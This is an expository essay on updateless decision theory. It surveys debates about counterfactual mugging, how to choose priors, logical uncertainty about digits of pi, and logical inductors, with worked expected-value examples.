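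Nesov's readers don't usually notice that they have made this choice. Demski describes the habit in a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. The problem says the coin has landed tails, but people applying UDT to it construct a prior in which heads and tails are equally likely. Demski thinks the step from a problem's wording to a suitable prior is extremely important and deserves study in its own right.

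### An urn in place of the coin

The LessWrong contributor MBlume had raised the same issue within weeks of Nesov's post. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), MBlume asks people who would pay where their probability of one half comes from. MBlume replaces the coin with an urn containing either a red marble or a blue one. If the marble is red, the Predictor gives you 1,000 units of utility, provided you would have paid on blue. If it is blue, the Predictor asks you for 1,000 units. The marble turns out to be blue.

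If q is the prior probability of red, the policy of paying is worth

q × 1,000 − (1 − q) × 1,000 = (2q − 1) × 1,000.

This is positive only if q is more than one half. In Nesov's game the reward is a hundred times the request, so paying is the better choice under almost any reasonable prior. MBlume's stakes are equal, so small differences in the prior can change the answer. MBlume then makes the prior hard to determine. You have studied the urn for years, and your estimate has gone up and down. Without your knowledge, other people have run a prediction market on the marble's colour, and the Predictor now shows you a chart of its prices. Which of these numbers should you use as your prior?

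One commenter thought you should obviously use the probability you believe now, since it already takes your earlier estimates into account. But you now know that the marble is blue, so this probability is zero, and using it means refusing in Nesov's game as well. Another commenter said that looking into the urn after the Predictor has announced the colour doesn't count, and that the hard part is saying what does. People normally estimate a probability given the facts that led them to ask about it, but here they must leave some of those facts out. The commenter compared this to hindsight bias in law. A court deciding whether somebody took reasonable care must consider what that person could have foreseen, even though it knows what happened.

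A simplified version of the urn suggests an answer that nobody in the thread gave. Suppose red and blue are equally likely at first, and you run a single test of the marble's colour that is right 80% of the time. The Predictor then tells you that the marble is blue. Your policy can depend on the test result, for instance by paying only if the test indicated red. Whether this is a good policy depends on how the Predictor, when the marble is red, works out what you would have done if it were blue. It might hold your test result fixed, or it might work out what the test would have indicated for a blue marble.

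| Policy | Test result held fixed | Test worked out afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Pay only if the test indicated red | +300 | 0 |

In the first column, the last policy wins 1,000 when the marble is red and the test was right (a probability of 0.4) and loses 1,000 when the marble is blue and the test was wrong (a probability of 0.1). In the second column, the Predictor finds that a blue marble would have produced a red result only 20% of the time. The policy earns the reward on 20% of red marbles and loses the same amount on 20% of blue ones, so the gains and losses cancel out.

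If everything you learned before the announcement would have been the same whatever the marble's colour, the answer to MBlume's question is therefore that you should use your last estimate before the announcement, market prices included. An updateless agent that starts from its very first prior will do this too, since its policy is to pay if the evidence by then favours red. It would have to use an earlier estimate only if the evidence itself would have differed with the marble's colour, as it normally would if the agent had been studying the real urn.

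### How far back to go

Few people have a first prior they could write down, and it isn't clear that an agent who had one should trust it. Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) asks how far back an agent should go when it honours commitments it never made. Wyeth spent a week talking to researchers who work on updateless theories and found that they disagreed. The strongest view, which Wyeth thinks may be the original one, is that the agent should go back as early as possible, even to before it existed, because somebody may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it.

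From that standpoint the agent knows only what it can work out about the universe by pure reason. Wyeth objects that priors are "just mistaken beliefs" unless they capture something about reality, and that an agent which keeps acting on bad enough ones may never find out. It would be safer to start from the agent's creation, or shortly afterwards, when it knows some basic facts about the world. Wyeth says the agent can't simply make all its commitments at that point, because no real agent can think through every possible commitment at once. It therefore has to work out later what it would have committed to.

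Wyeth prefers an EDT agent that uses everything it currently knows to choose policies for the future, which Stastny calls Son of EDT. Such an agent should do well in predictor problems it anticipated. However, an agent that first hears of Nesov's game after the coin lands tails keeps its $100, and Wyeth seems content with this. Wyeth acknowledges that the proposal doesn't entirely avoid the original worry, because an agent that can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation may commit itself to policies while it still knows almost nothing.

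Demski reaches a similar worry through a longer version of Nesov's game. The Predictor returns every week and asks for another $100, always on the strength of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, it would have brought $10,000 every week to an agent that would have paid. Over 100 weeks, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $495,000.

If the coin were tossed again each week, a payer could count on roughly that total. But here the payer has seen tails in the first week and keeps losing money for as long as the Predictor keeps coming. UDT recommends paying forever. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many readers who were happy to pay at first will feel foolish.

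As a possible remedy, Demski describes a condition called eventual learning. The agent follows UDT, but its prior gradually catches up with its observations, so it eventually takes account of each fact it has learned. Suppose the delay is 20 weeks. After tails, the agent pays $2,000 and then stops. After heads, it would have received $200,000, so its policy is worth $99,000 by the original prior. That is $396,000 less than paying for all 100 weeks, and a committed updateless agent would consider stopping early a plain mistake.

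Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires eventual learning, and presents the opposing case through an imaginary critic. The critic says that UDT departs from what looks best in the present situation only when it has a good reason, and that an agent has to trust its own prior. Demski replies that a reason that comes from the prior isn't necessarily a good one. In a supporting example, designers are building an AI that already has the right goals and needs only a prior. They have narrowed the candidates to two and can't tell which represents their own beliefs, but the AI could find out. If an equal mixture of the two would lead to disaster, the AI should obviously learn which is correct and use that one. Demski thinks that people are in the same position, still working out which prior they endorse.

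This is a good reason to be willing to revise one's first beliefs, but a weaker reason to stop paying the weekly Predictor. The person in that game has seen how the coin landed, but hasn't discovered that one half was the wrong probability for it. An agent that revises its prior because it has found a better one could still give a fair coin even odds in the new prior.

### Soto's criticism

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that choosing a prior causes the most trouble when several agents must each choose one. In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to any suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. He said they can learn whatever they like, because learning something just means responding to it as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the real issue is whether an agent should let its later actions depend on a given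 piece of information. If it does, it can respond well to more situations, but others may be able to exploit it. No rule settles this independently of the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors will decide differently.

The game of Chicken, which Soto uses, illustrates the danger. Two players can each press on or give way. Suppose a player gets 10 for pressing on when the other gives way, −10 for giving way when the other presses on, 0 if both give way and −100 if both press on. A player who waits to see what the other does never crashes, but an opponent who knows this will press on and take the 10. If a player must choose first, and gives probability p to the other's giving way, pressing on is better when

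10p − 100(1 − p) > −10(1 − p),

which is true when p is above 90%. Two updateless players who each start out 95% sure that the other will give way will both commit to pressing on, and both lose 100. Each has followed the best policy by its own prior.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use, because that decision would depend on all the facts and an opponent could exploit it as before. He thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complicated environments, partly because they would be stuck with poor priors. His essay is about bargaining between superintelligent AI systems, and he has found no convincing argument that their beliefs would converge enough to prevent such collisions.

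None of this counts directly against paying in Nesov's game, where the coin is fair by stipulation and nobody else is choosing a policy. But it makes it harder to argue from that game to a general rule of never updating. Two days after the essay, Soto published a follow-up on partly updateless theories, which ignore some kinds of information and use others. One example would be the agent that ignores the open envelope but not the coin.

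## When the fact is mathematical

In September 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with a digit of pi, a variant called logical counterfactual mugging. The Predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, the Predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if you would hand over the $100 given an even digit.

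People usually think that a coin could have landed the other way, but that the 10,000th digit of pi could never have been odd. Nesov designed the new game to challenge that distinction. His original coin was deterministic, so the laws of physics had already settled how it would land, yet readers could imagine it landing heads. The two cases still differ, because one can describe a consistent world in which the coin lands heads and everything the agent knew beforehand is still true, whereas the definition of pi rules out an odd 10,000th digit.

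### Uncertainty about provable facts

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that logic and mathematics already settle. Demski and Garrabrant describe a video-game player, Alexei, who can hold an entire game in his head. He may not know the empirical fact of which game he is playing, but once he does, he also knows what every sequence of button presses would do.

Real reasoners can't work out every mathematical fact. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, opens by asking the reader for the 10^100th digit of pi. Someone who can't calculate it may still have to decide which bets on it to accept. They can sensibly assign a probability of 1/2 to the digit being even, since five of the ten possible digits are even and they know of no pattern that favours those five.

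Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi imply the digit's parity, so anyone certain of the axioms should give "even" a probability of 0 or 1. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), one participant concluded that the correct treatment of logical uncertainty might not be fully Bayesian. Another replied that one half is consistent with what a person knows before doing the calculation. That reply is good advice for betting, but it doesn't settle which of the usual rules of probability a limited reasoner should keep.

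A third participant imagined an ordinary fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. The only reason you don't know the fact is that you haven't solved the problem. It would be odd to bet on the fact at even odds but refuse to give any odds on the answer.

### The designer's argument

The 2012 post argues that an agent willing to bet on a digit of pi should also want to pay the Predictor. Suppose an AI can't calculate the millionth digit. It has to write a successor program that will play Nesov's game with that digit, and the successor will have all the computing power it needs. The winnings go to the original AI. The argument has four steps:

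1. The AI has to decide only whether its successor should pay when the Predictor asks.
2. Writing a successor that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
3. The AI gives each parity a probability of one half, so the bet is worth $4,950.
4. The AI therefore writes a successor that pays, even though the successor will be able to prove that the digit is even.

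A successor that calculated the digit and then refused would break the plan behind its design. So would a single AI that became powerful enough to calculate the digit and then refused.

To avoid this, the AI would need what the post calls a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after proving or disproving the statements. It would still care about worlds it knows are impossible, and might accept bargains that benefit its copies in a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

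But an agent with a logical prior shouldn't stop doing arithmetic. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which came out of a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a further requirement. The agent should pay in logical counterfactual mugging, but calculate the digit first if someone offers a direct bet on it. Take a bet with the same stakes, $10,000 if the digit is odd and −$100 if it is even. Accepting without calculating is worth $4,950. Calculating first, and accepting only if the digit is odd, is worth

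0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $5,000.

An updateless agent can do this without revising its prior. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a commenter describes two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other costing $10,000 to open. The agent can find out which is which by doing a long calculation. If it has time, it does best to run the calculation and open the envelope with the $100. If it doesn't have time, it should open neither, since choosing at random would lose $4,950 on average.

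The same possibility causes trouble for the designer's argument, because besides a program that always pays or one that never does, the AI could write one that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. Suppose the digit is odd. The Predictor then has to work out what this program would have done if the digit were even. If the Predictor only tells the program that the digit is even, the program can calculate the digit itself, get an odd result and pay. If the Predictor also alters the calculation to return "even", the program doesn't pay.

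| Successor program | Digit is even | Digit is odd, program can check | Digit is odd, Predictor alters the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, and pay only if odd | $0 | +$10,000 | $0 |

When the program can check the mathematical fact, the version that calculates is worth $5,000, the same as calculating before a direct bet. The AI prefers an always-paying program only if the Predictor's forecast goes beyond what the program does after calculating the actual answer. So the argument needs an account of what the program would have done if the arithmetic had come out differently.

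### Whether there is an alternative

A commenter on the 2012 post doubts that any such account exists. The Predictor asks what the agent would have done if the digit had been even and the agent had verified this. But if the digit is odd, verifying it would have shown that. The Predictor could ask about an agent that doesn't verify, but then it can lie to the agent. It could also ask what would happen if the verification malfunctioned, but that turns the game into a problem about trusting one's own mind. The reply concedes that stating the problem now looks about as hard as solving it.

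Nesov's readers had raised a similar point in 2009. One asked whether Nesov would still pay if the Predictor replaced the digit of pi with "the smallest non-negative integer", or just 0. If not, what is special about the digit of pi? If so, how does anyone work out what would happen if 0 were odd? The commenter eventually concluded that such questions have no objective answer, because the Predictor's answer would depend on details of its program. An agent that knew those details could redesign itself to collect the reward, but no single way of deciding could satisfy every Predictor.

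The designer's argument partly answers this. A designer who already knows that 0 is even gives no weight to its being odd, and so expects a program that pays to lose $100. One participant in the 2012 discussion made this point about a "coin" as simple as whether 1 = 1, which an agent would have worked out before it could commit to anything. On this view, the digit is different because the designer didn't know it. The drawback is that a sufficiently ignorant designer would also want its successor to pay when the bet is on whether 0 is even.

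Nesov thought the two cases differ only in degree. Few of an agent's other beliefs depend on the 10,000th digit of pi, so one can imagine changing the agent's belief about that digit alone. Whether a small number is even is tied to nearly everything else the agent knows about arithmetic. He expected that belief to be much harder to change, though he didn't think the change was meaningless.

Another reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Long multiplication in decimal would give 38, but a binary calculation may never use 3 × 3. Nesov asked "Which 3\*3?" in reply, because he thought the fact had to have a particular place in the procedure before anyone could vary it. His reply clarifies his view but also supports the objection, because two people who agree about all of mathematics can get different answers to the same hypothetical question.

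Nesov also mentioned a way to avoid imagining false mathematics. If the Predictor chose the digit's position at random, the alternative to the 10,000th digit is a different digit, such as the 10,001st, which is 5 and therefore odd. This works for simple facts too. If the Predictor picks a whole number at random and gets 0, it could have picked 1. A participant in the 2012 discussion was willing to pay even over a fact as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, provided he could verify that the Predictor had made an honest attempt at randomness.

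That condition is reasonable for someone facing a real offer, but the agent's uncertainty about which question the Predictor chose now plays the role of the ordinary coin. The game therefore no longer tests whether the agent should care about a mathematical impossibility.

### Editing the agent's calculation

Nesov's main proposal is to define the alternative by changing the agent's program. In his example, the program calculates the 10,001st digit, tests whether it is odd, and pays if the test returns "true". The Predictor replaces the test with "false" and runs the edited program. It doesn't pay, so the agent gets no reward, even though the digit is odd and the original program would have paid.

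The Predictor replaces the calculation of pi with a fixed answer, and the result is an ordinary program that it can run. This involves no contradiction, because the Predictor isn't trying to make a correct calculation give a wrong answer.

It is hard to find the right place to edit. Nesov acknowledged that an agent's calculation might be hidden in obscure code, with no separate step that tests the digit. He held that the meaning of the question determines which part of the program the Predictor should change. That may be true of his short examples, but it is less clear that meaning can determine this in a large program that reaches the same answer by several routes.

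Suppose two programs both calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. One uses a clearly labelled routine, while the other spreads the work over thousands of disguised steps that the Predictor fails to recognise. If the digit is odd, the Predictor edits the first program and forecasts a refusal. The edit does not affect the second program, which still finds an odd digit and pays, so only the second gets $10,000. The two programs behave identically when unedited, so the Predictor has rewarded the second only for the way it does arithmetic.

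In a comment under Nesov's post, Wei Dai suggested treating the problem as uncertainty about one's own source code. If an agent's calculation gives "even", either the digit is even or the agent is an edited copy inside the Predictor's forecast. The agent can't tell which, so it should act as though it doesn't know the digit. It therefore pays, without having to believe that a mathematical truth could have been otherwise.

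This is an attractive explanation of why a smart agent might pay, but it works only if the Predictor might really run such a copy. The same condition applies in the original game to the agent's suspicion that it is a simulation.

### Short proofs from a false assumption

Another way to define the alternative is to compare proofs. In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. When the digit is odd, one can therefore prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". A participant in the 2012 discussion proposed that the Predictor believe whichever statement has the shorter proof.

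The proof that an always-paying program pays is short, since one only has to read its code. A proof that it refuses is much longer, because one would have to calculate a million digits, show that the last digit is odd, and derive the refusal from the contradiction with the assumption that this digit is even.

The rule also handles a program that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. If the digit is assumed to be even, a proof of a few lines shows from the code that the program refuses, while proving that it pays requires the full calculation. The Predictor reaches the same forecast as it would by editing, without having to find the place to edit. The rule can still fail if the calculation is disguised and there is no short proof that it concerns the digit.

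The rule works only when the digit is hard to prove. One commenter asked what would happen if someone found a very short proof of the digit's parity. The proofs that go through a contradiction would then be short too, and an agent might miss the reward because it couldn't shorten the proof that it pays. Someone replied that a logical coin may have to be harder to settle than basic facts about the agent. This excludes 0, as one would want, but it makes the answer depend on the relative difficulty of two proofs. Another commenter noted that proof lengths also depend on the axioms. A theorem adopted as an axiom takes no space to prove, so agents that start from different axioms may disagree about what follows from an even digit.

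In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein use "counterpossibles" to mean hypothetical statements that start from a logical impossibility. They try one approach based on graphs and another based on searching for proofs. They think a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs some account of counterpossibles, so the problem extends beyond bets on pi. A deterministic agent that considers an act it won't take is also considering something that contradicts its own program.

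The 2013 workshop notes turn the preference for short proofs into probabilities. Suppose several incompatible results each have a proof, with lengths L₁, L₂ and so on. If w(L) is a weight that falls as proofs get longer, the first result has probability

w(L₁) / (w(L₁) + w(L₂) + …).

If each additional symbol halves the weight, and one of two possible results has a proof ten symbols shorter than the other's, that result has a probability of about 99.9%.

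The notes then use this to build a logical prior. One theory adds to the usual axioms of arithmetic the assumption that the billionth digit of pi is even, and a second theory adds the assumption that it is odd. One of the two must be inconsistent, but its short proofs will mostly look sensible. The agent gives each theory a weight of one half and samples proofs of what the agent would earn from each action. Paying the Predictor earns $10,000 in the odd theory and loses $100 in the even one, so the agent pays.

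As it stood, this algorithm would also have accepted a direct bet without calculating anything, because it chose its answer while giving equal weight to both theories. The workshop solved this by having the agent choose a program to run instead of an answer. The program "calculate the digit, then bet if it is odd" earns $10,000 in the odd theory and loses nothing in the even one, so the agent chooses it for the direct bet.

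Two simpler constructions had already failed. One built theories by adding axioms one at a time, checking only that no short proof led to a contradiction. It could get stuck because adding either a statement or its negation might allow a short proof of a contradiction. The other scored theories by how many consistency checks they passed. Under that definition, the axioms of arithmetic implied both that arithmetic is consistent and that it isn't.

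The successful version still needs someone to choose the theories and their weights. If the agent gives the odd theory a weight below 1/101, it refuses to pay, just as it would with a coin it had always expected to land tails.

### Choosing an early logical prior

Logical inductors offer a less artificial way to get early beliefs about mathematics. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can keep profiting from its mistakes without risking large losses.

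In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposes running such an inductor for a short time and using its early probabilities to choose a policy. The policy determines how the agent uses what the inductor learns when it runs for longer. If the digit is too hard to work out in the early stage, the agent commits to paying the Predictor. It can still do its arithmetic before a direct bet, because the policy can include acting on the later probabilities in that case.

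Demski calls this a "dirty trick", because nothing determines how long the early stage should last. If it is too long, the inductor has already worked out the digit and the agent refuses to pay. If it is too short, the inductor may assign unreasonable probabilities to everything else, and the agent will be stuck with a policy based on them. The easier the mathematical fact, the crazier the possibilities the agent has to take seriously in order to pay. Choosing the length of the early stage is like choosing a starting date for beliefs about ordinary facts, except that going back far enough now means discarding knowledge of arithmetic.

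A reader of Demski's later essay suggested that if a Predictor keeps asking you for money over the same digit, and you would have found out the digit by yourself after 1,000 days, perhaps you should stop paying then. This would keep an agent from paying forever over a fact it was bound to learn. But it doesn't satisfy the designer, who values the reward after day 1,000 just as much as the reward before it.

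The agent also can't simply return to the beliefs it had before it knew the digit. Garrabrant explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that a logical inductor's beliefs don't come from updating a fixed prior on evidence, so there is no prior to return to. *Operationalizing FDT* identifies the same problem in functional decision theory, which needs a way to "forget" logical facts before it can determine what depends on them. An agent might restore an earlier state of its own mind or erase certain arguments, but the post doesn't propose a specific way to do either.

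Considering many digits instead of one doesn't remove the need for a prior, because someone has to choose which digits to include, and that choice plays the same role as a prior. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) describes a series of games played with consecutive digits of pi. About half the digits are odd, so an agent that always pays does better on average than one that always refuses. If the series includes only the even digits, however, refusing does better. An agent facing a particular even digit is in the same situation in both series, but paying is the better policy in the first and refusing is better in the second.

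### An inductor that knows the digits

A universal inductor looked like a promising way to represent ignorance of mathematical facts. It is roughly a logical inductor that hasn't been shown any theorems, and its beliefs at each stage form a proper probability distribution. An agent could therefore start with those beliefs and choose a policy in the ordinary updateless way.

*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why this doesn't help with pi. A short program can produce all the digits of pi, but a sequence that matches pi for a very long time and then departs from it needs a longer description. A powerful universal inductor given enough early digits therefore assigns high probability to the correct later ones, even without being given the axioms of arithmetic. It is uncertain about which mathematical theory applies, which is different from being uncertain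 about the result of a calculation.

Suppose such an inductor has run long enough to give a probability of 99.9% to the true parity of the Predictor's digit. With Nesov's stakes, the policy of paying is worth

0.999 × $10,000 − 0.001 × $100 = $9,989.90 if the digit is really odd,

0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90 if it is really even.

The agent adopts a policy of paying if the digit is odd, in which case the Predictor never asks for money, and refusing if the digit is even. If this works, the agent collects the reward when the digit is odd and never pays when the digit is even and the reward is impossible.

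It works only if the Predictor's forecast doesn't change what the inductor knows about the digit. The Predictor might instead try to edit that knowledge, but this is especially hard with a universal inductor, because its probabilities come from an enormous number of trading programs. Some calculate pi by standard formulas, some use random sampling, some work on encrypted numbers, and some check themselves for tampering. To make them all agree on a false digit, the Predictor would have to change other facts to match, and eventually most of mathematics.

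If the Predictor edits only the calculations it can recognise, its forecast depends on how much those calculations influence the inductor's prices. Two inductors with the same beliefs could get different forecasts, as the plain and disguised programs did. Choosing a policy then looks more like trying to influence a program the Predictor runs in this world than like caring about a world where pi is different.

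This is a serious difficulty for a general theory of logical updatelessness, but it doesn't apply to every mathematical coin. If the digit is too distant for the inductor to calculate in the time available, the inductor can't determine its parity either, and the Predictor may not have to invent a false digit. Suppose nobody can calculate the digit at first, and the Predictor writes down p, its probability that the agent will pay $1 if the digit is even. Later, everybody can calculate the digit. If it is odd, the agent receives $10 with probability p. If it is even, the agent can choose whether to pay $1.

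For an agent that is certain to pay, and whose reliability the Predictor recognises, the game is worth

0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50.

An agent that will calculate the digit and refuse gets nothing, because the Predictor sets p to zero. The Predictor set p before it knew the digit's parity, so p is an ordinary conditional probability and the alternative is well defined. This defends the designer's argument in the case where it is most plausible, when neither the designer nor the Predictor knows the digit. It doesn't give an agent that always knew the digit any reason to pay.

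Demski has suggested doing the same with the card game between Alice and Bob. A random-number program that neither of them can predict determines whether her card is High or Low. When Alice hides the card, Bob has to consider what she would do with either card under each policy. He doesn't know the program's result, so he doesn't have to imagine false arithmetic. Judged by the prior, Alice still does better if she hides a Low card, even though a High one was mathematically impossible.

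### The two-sided game with a digit of pi

In 2020, Leong adapted his two-sided game to a digit of pi. The Predictor tells you the 10,000th digit and, whether it is odd or even, asks for $100. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had it told you the digit had the opposite parity. As with the coin, an agent that always pays gains $9,900 and one that always refuses gets nothing.

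The agent receives the $9,900 in the real world, so preferring it doesn't require caring about an impossible one. The comparison also doesn't depend on a logical prior, since even a designer who knew the digit all along would rather build an agent that always pays than one that always refuses. Choosing between those two policies therefore doesn't require deciding how much arithmetic to unlearn.

Leong made the alternative well defined by the same method as for Parfit's hitchhiker. The Predictor gives the agent's decision procedure the false input that the digit has the opposite parity and checks whether the procedure returns "pay". Leong concluded that people should pay in the one-sided mathematical game too. The inference from the two-sided game is no stronger here than it was with the coin, since an agent can pay in the two-sided game for the sake of its own money.

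Defining the alternative this way doesn't help if the agent can check what it hears. Consider a policy of calculating the digit and paying only if the Predictor's statement about it is false:

| Policy | Predictor only makes a false statement | Predictor also alters the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if the statement is false | +$10,000 | $0 |

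In reality the Predictor tells the truth, so the checking agent keeps its $100. In the forecast it notices the false statement, pays, and so earns the $10,000. It ends up with $100 more than an agent that always pays, whichever parity the digit has. This policy is the mathematical counterpart of watching for a coin that moves in a physically impossible way. Leong had prevented that by having the coin tossed out of sight, and here he prevents checking by using a digit that the agent can't calculate.

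The game therefore works for a distant enough digit but fails for the parity of 0, because any agent that can do arithmetic will recognise "0 is odd" as false. The Predictor could hide this by altering the agent's arithmetic too. The checking agent would then refuse in the forecast and get nothing, but the Predictor would again have to find every part of the agent's mind that knows the answer.
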